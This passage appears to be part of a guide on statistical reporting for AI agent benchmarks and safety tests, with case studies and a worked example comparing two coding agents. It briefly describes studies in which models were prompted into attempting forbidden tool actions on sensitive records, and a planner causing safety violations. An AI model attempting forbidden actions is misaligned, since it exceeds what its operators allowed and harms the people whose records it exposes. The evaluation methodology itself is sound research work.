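| Scenes to plan for | 2 | 78% |

The last row is the relevant one for a claim about reasoning, and it rules out very little. The planners also behaved differently. With targets moderately out of reach, the model left the block an average of 32 centimetres from the target, and the script left it 22 centimetres away. The model also caused safety violations at low and medium intensities, where the script caused none. The success rates don't reflect these differences because both planners failed every one of those runs. Joy warns that the study covers a single task and model, but "zero deficit" is much too strong a conclusion even for that task.

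### When a missed difference is the costlier mistake

In an ordinary comparison, a false positive might lead a team to buy the wrong agent. In a safety test, a false positive might delay a release, while a false negative could put a dangerous agent into use. The conventional test limits the risk of false positives much more strictly than the risk of false negatives.

Suppose the current agent does something harmful in 2% of runs, and its replacement in 6%. With 40 independent runs of each, Fisher's test detects the difference 1.5% of the time. The developer could report "no significant increase in harmful behaviour" after nearly every such comparison. Worse, a developer who wanted that result would have a reason to do as few runs as possible.

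Hoenig and Heisey describe growing support for reversing the burden of proof in areas such as product safety. The null hypothesis is then that the new agent is more harmful by at least the margin, and the developer must collect enough data to reject it. Small tests no longer help the developer, because they fail to reject the null hypothesis. However, if both agents cause harm in 2% of runs, it takes about 600 runs of each to show that the new one is less than two percentage points worse. A team that can't do that many runs can still restrict what the agent may do, but it shouldn't describe the agent as no more harmful. Altman and Bland argue that the effort should depend on how serious the suspected harm is and how many people are exposed to it.

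#### A laboratory trial with few successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The trial randomly assigned 153 people to work for eight weeks with either internet access alone or internet access plus language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

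Newcombe's interval for the effect of the models runs from −10 to +7 percentage points. That is wide relative to the 6.6% of people who succeeded without models, since a gain of seven points would roughly double the number who could do the work. The paper's interval for the ratio of success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, shows this more clearly, because it means models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

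Hong and colleagues planned their sample size assuming success rates of 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which is a reasonable calculation because the assumed effect didn't come from the result. They also fitted a Bayesian model that shares information across all five tasks, four of which had higher success rates with models. It estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the main sequence, with a 78% probability that models help. The raw result for the main sequence favored the group without models by one person, and the other tasks outweighed that difference, so the estimate depends on how similar the tasks are assumed to be.

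Hong and colleagues conclude that models from mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. For the main sequence, the interval is too wide to support even this cautious conclusion. Their statement that low success rates limit what the trial can show is more accurate. Later models could also have a different effect.

#### Blocking forbidden actions

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether agents try fewer forbidden actions when software blocks them. The study gave six models tools for looking up sensitive records, along with requests designed to talk the models into misusing those tools. For each model, the study compared about 252 runs with blocking to about 252 without it. The share of runs with no forbidden attempt did not differ significantly for any model. The largest difference was 4.5 percentage points, and every p-value was above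 0.27.

Several of the six models avoided forbidden actions in about 30% of runs. For such a model, the confidence interval around a 4.5-point difference runs from −3.5 to 12.5 points. This interval treats the runs as independent, although they cover 42 scenarios, each with two wordings and three repeats. It may well be too wide, because both conditions used the same scenarios and much of the variation in difficulty should cancel out. Combining all six models would estimate the average effect much more precisely, to within about three points either side, again assuming independent runs.

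In their results section, Cartagena and Teixeira say that the test could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points and that a smaller deterrent effect remains possible. In their introduction, they omit this caveat and say that models attempt forbidden actions "at the same rate" with and without blocking.

The scoring is a bigger problem than the sample size. A run counts as unsafe once the agent attempts one forbidden action, but the agent learns that these actions are blocked only when the software refuses an attempt, and by then the run is already unsafe. An agent that stops after one refusal gets the same score as an agent that keeps trying, so this measure could hardly have shown a deterrent effect with any number of runs. Counting forbidden attempts after the first refusal would test directly for deterrence.

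## What an agent benchmark report should state

Cartagena and Teixeira's paper describes exactly what counts as an unsafe run, so readers can see why its test could hardly have found a deterrent effect. Many published results don't include enough detail for that kind of check.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A model did the first screening, and 29 experts reviewed the papers that qualified. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released on their own, so it doesn't show how agent developers report results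 now.

The same review found that 17.1% of the benchmarks chose at least some of their items at random, and 7.0% chose all of them that way. For the rest, an interval for performance on items in general depends on the assumption that the chosen items resemble a random sample.

Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* describes the error bars he has seen developers publish, though he did not survey them systematically. Almost all showed one standard error on either side of the score, often without a clear label. METR's chart of time horizons was the only one he found with 95% intervals.

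Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". As Arawjo points out, readers can't tell from this whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. Taken literally, the label also means the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. For agent A in the running example, resampling runs within each scenario gives a standard error of about 5 points, but the standard error for scenarios in general is 12.5 points.

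Run counts are sometimes easier to find. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic by default averaged five trials at maximum reasoning effort for the coding results of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic took competitors' scores from their reports instead of rerunning the models. Averaging makes Anthropic's scores steadier, but the competitors may have used different tools or limits. Readers also can't make a paired comparison without results for each problem.

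### What the guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments in early 2026 on draft voluntary guidance for evaluators. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. In a separate report on statistical models, NIST adds that evaluators should disclose their assumptions and state whether a score describes only the tested questions or similar ones too.

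The researchers at Princeton University want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats their number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They argue that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its owner can fix those failures or keep the agent away from those tasks, but neither is possible if it fails different tasks on each run. The researchers use five runs per task and want reports to include the variance between runs of each task. They also want the worst outcomes reported, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count as equal failures in an average.

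The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) proposes reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Evaluators would also state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limitations, and any conflict of interest.

Baltes and colleagues (2025) wrote guidelines for software engineering studies that use language models. According to Arawjo, the guidelines call for "appropriate inferential statistics" and suggest bootstrap comparisons as one option, but in his simulations these were often unreliable for small samples. The guidelines also call for a measure of agreement between model judges and people, but don't explain how to use it in the analysis.

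Miller proposes two tables. The first gives the number of questions, the number of clusters if the questions are related, and each score with its standard error in parentheses. The second gives the difference between each pair of models, with its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between their scores. Mustahsan and colleagues would add the intraclass correlation and the variance between runs of the same question.

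### Where the advice conflicts

Miller puts standard errors beside individual scores, while Arawjo and the Canadian institute want 95% intervals. Arawjo still wants developers to report standard errors, but he objects to using them as error bars. A bar of one standard error on either side contains the true value only about 68% of the time, yet people read it as nearly certain to contain it.

Standard errors let a reader compare scores from two separate reports. As Miller shows, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, even if the evaluators used different random samples of questions. But with eight scenarios, a reader who multiplies a standard error by 1.96 gets an interval that is too narrow. A report on a small test should therefore give the 95% interval and the method used to calculate it, with the standard error as an extra.

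Sources conflict more seriously over how to compare two agents. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of one model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%, and another that answers 87 correctly. It suggests that because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think either model is better.

That conclusion is right for these scores. Even if the second model answered the same 83 questions correctly and four more, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.125. But overlap between intervals is generally an unreliable test of whether two models differ. If the second model answered the same 83 and seven more, its interval of 83% to 94% would still overlap the first model's, but the p-value would be 0.016.

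In the running example, the t intervals are 40% to 100% for A and 15% to 85% for B. They overlap from 40% to 85%, but the paired t interval for A's lead is 5 to 35 points. A report that compares agents therefore needs an interval for the difference, as Miller and Arawjo both recommend.

The intraclass correlation is much harder to report well from a small test. Mustahsan and colleagues advise aiming for a standard error of at most 0.03. By the usual approximation, reaching that for agent A's correlation of 0.45 would take about 260 scenarios with five runs each. An evaluator with eight scenarios can instead print the number of successes on each, so that readers can calculate the correlation themselves.

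### What a reader needs to check a claim

| What to report | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | It limits how much the test can show about new scenarios. |
| Runs of each scenario | Without it, nobody can separate an agent's inconsistency from differences in difficulty. |
| How the team chose the scenarios | The results apply to other scenarios only if these resemble them. |
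| Agent version, prompt, tools and limits | Changing any of these creates a different agent. |
| Treatment of crashes and timeouts | Leaving them out can help an agent that gets stuck on hard scenarios. |
| Scoring rule, and who or what applied it | Partial credit can reverse a ranking, and so can a biased judge. |
| Each agent's successes on each scenario | Readers can repeat the analysis, try another test or spot a broken scenario. |
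| Planned comparison and test | A team that chooses the test afterwards can pick the p-value it likes. |
| Difference between the agents, with its interval | The interval shows which gaps the data rule out. |
| All comparisons made | One significant result in twenty is about what luck alone would produce. |

The number of runs matters even when the p-value is low. Jarmak cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych that compared single scores from pairs of identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level. The tests accounted for chance differences in which items each system got right, but one score per system can't show how much the score would vary if someone built or ran the system again.

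The way a team chose its scenarios can also favour one agent. Teams often take scenarios from the current agent's real failures. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the current agent will probably do better the next time, but the scenarios will still include more of its weak points than its rival's. A new agent could win on such a set without being better at the work as a whole.

Changing settings can alter a score by more than the gap between many models. Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5's family of models scored about 11.5% on FrontierCode Diamond, a coding benchmark, at low reasoning effort and 30.9% at maximum effort. More effort does not always improve the score, however. Two days after publishing Claude Fable 5's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected the effort level for the model's best result on another benchmark, Vending-Bench, from "max" to "high". A dated list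 of such corrections lets people who have already used a result see what changed.

The report should also include the exact prompt. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts on 53 tasks, and the median gap in accuracy between formats was 7.5 points. Jarmak warns that most of these were classification tasks, so the figure may not apply to agents that work for hours.

The team should decide how to score timeouts before the first run. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each attempt after 120 seconds and counted failed runs as wrong answers, because a user would also have received no answer. Other evaluators leave such runs out. Suppose four of agent B's 20 failed runs were timeouts. Leaving them out would raise B's solution rate from 50% to 56% and shrink A's lead from 20 points to 14. A crash in the evaluator's own server isn't the agent's fault, so the team can reasonably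 repeat those runs if it does so for both agents and reports how many there were.

The number of successes on each scenario is probably the most useful item in the table, and teams often leave it out. The success rates that Bouzenia and colleagues published for their 35 tasks let readers calculate only a range of possible McNemar p-values. Two columns of per-task results would have let them calculate the exact values.

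### Two ways to report the same result

A poor results paragraph for the running example might read:

> Agent A significantly outperformed agent B, solving 40% more tasks (70% vs. 50%, p = 0.018). These results establish A as the stronger software engineer.

The percentages and the p-value are correct, but the number of scenarios, eight, is missing, and "tasks" here means runs. The p-value comes from the paired t-test and is the smallest of the nine calculated earlier, which go up to 0.5. Eight bug reports also can't establish which agent is the better software engineer.

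A sound paragraph is longer. The dates, limits and other details below are invented, like the data.

> We compared agent A (version 1.4), which our team built, with agent B (version 2.0). We drew eight bug reports at random from the 60 that our company closed in September, and each agent made five runs on each. Both agents had the same tools and a limit of 30 minutes per run; the appendix gives the prompts and model settings. A run counted as solved if the final code passed every test, including tests that the agent could not see. We counted timeouts as failures (one for A, two for B). No run crashed. A solved 28 of 40 runs (70%) and B solved 20 of 40 (50%). On bug reports 1 to 8, A succeeded 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 0 times, and B succeeded 5, 4, 5, 2, 3, 1, 0 and 0 times. A's average lead was 20 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 40). Before the first run, we chose an exact sign-flip test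 on the eight differences between A and B, which gave p = 0.06. We made no other comparisons. The results favour A, but they are also compatible with no difference on bug reports of this kind.

The second version is about 200 words long, and a reader can recalculate every statistic in it. It also states that the evaluators built one of the agents, which the Canadian institute would count as a potential conflict of interest.

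### Dropping one scenario at a time

With few scenarios, one unusual result can produce the whole lead. To check for this, the evaluator removes each scenario in turn and recalculates. If the average lead over $n$ scenarios is $\bar d$ and the lead on scenario $i$ is $d_i$, the average without that scenario is

$$\bar d_{(-i)} = \frac{n\bar d - d_i}{n-1}.$$

For agents A and B, the results are as follows:

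| Scenario dropped | A's average lead on the other seven | Sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 8 | 22.9 points | 0.0625 |
| 2 or 5 | 20.0 points | 0.125 |
| 4, 6 or 7 | 17.1 points | 0.125 |

A stays ahead by a similar amount whichever scenario we drop, so no single scenario explains its lead. The p-value doubles when we drop any of the five scenarios on which A did better, because only four leads then remain in the test. The range from 17 to 23 points shows only how much the average depends on each scenario. It is not a confidence interval, and it is far narrower than the actual interval of 0 to 40.

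The check gives a different result for Jarmak's five coding tasks, where one configuration led by an average of 0.054 and by 0.300 on a single task. Without that task, the average is $(5 \times 0.054 - 0.300)/4$, or −0.0075, so the other configuration is slightly ahead. Jarmak then ran all five tasks three times with each configuration. On the task that had produced the lead, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. The remaining average lead was 0.0035, and its t statistic of 2.41 was below the 2.78 needed for significance with five tasks.

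Running every task again, as Jarmak did, is better than repeating only the surprising one. A team that repeats only the results it finds suspicious will correct the lucky scores it notices and keep the others. Deleting the surprising scenario is also wrong unless it is broken, because one agent may really be much better at that kind of task. If several scenarios come from the same repository or template, the evaluator should also drop all the scenarios from each source in turn, since removing one of four similar scenarios may change little.

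### What full reporting costs

Even a small team can report most of this list, since it takes only the time to write it down. The team already knows its settings and scoring rule, and the successes on each scenario in the running example are just 16 numbers.

Running each scenario three times instead of once roughly triples the number of model calls. Whether that is too expensive depends on the price of a run, which can be under two dollars or over two thousand.

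The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that outside evaluators often have little money and advises them to balance the number of items and trials against their budget. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. The document does not cover agent tests, but it suggests that many of its practices apply to them.

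Repeated runs, which Princeton requires, are worth paying for when consistency matters, as it does for an agent that will work without supervision. A team that wants to know which agent solves a higher share of scenarios should usually spend the money on more scenarios, if it can build them cheaply. It can run every scenario once and repeat a few, chosen at random in advance, to estimate how much results vary between runs.

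The team can also randomize incidental conditions, such as task order, across its runs instead of testing each one separately. Jarmak cites a 2021 study of machine-learning benchmarks by Bouthillier and colleagues, in which this approach gave nearly the same estimates as a full treatment of each condition while using about 1/51 of the computing.

Keeping scenarios secret is a better reason to leave details out of a report. If a team publishes its scenarios, developers may train later models on them, so the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends keeping at least part of a test set private. But a team can still number its scenarios and report the results for each without revealing what the agent had to do.

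A team that can run each scenario only once can still publish a useful report. In the first runs of the invented example, each agent solved five of the eight scenarios. The team could report those scores, list which scenarios each agent solved, and say that the test was too small to tell the agents apart, but it could not claim that they are equally good. It could also pick the cheaper agent for now and state that price was the reason.
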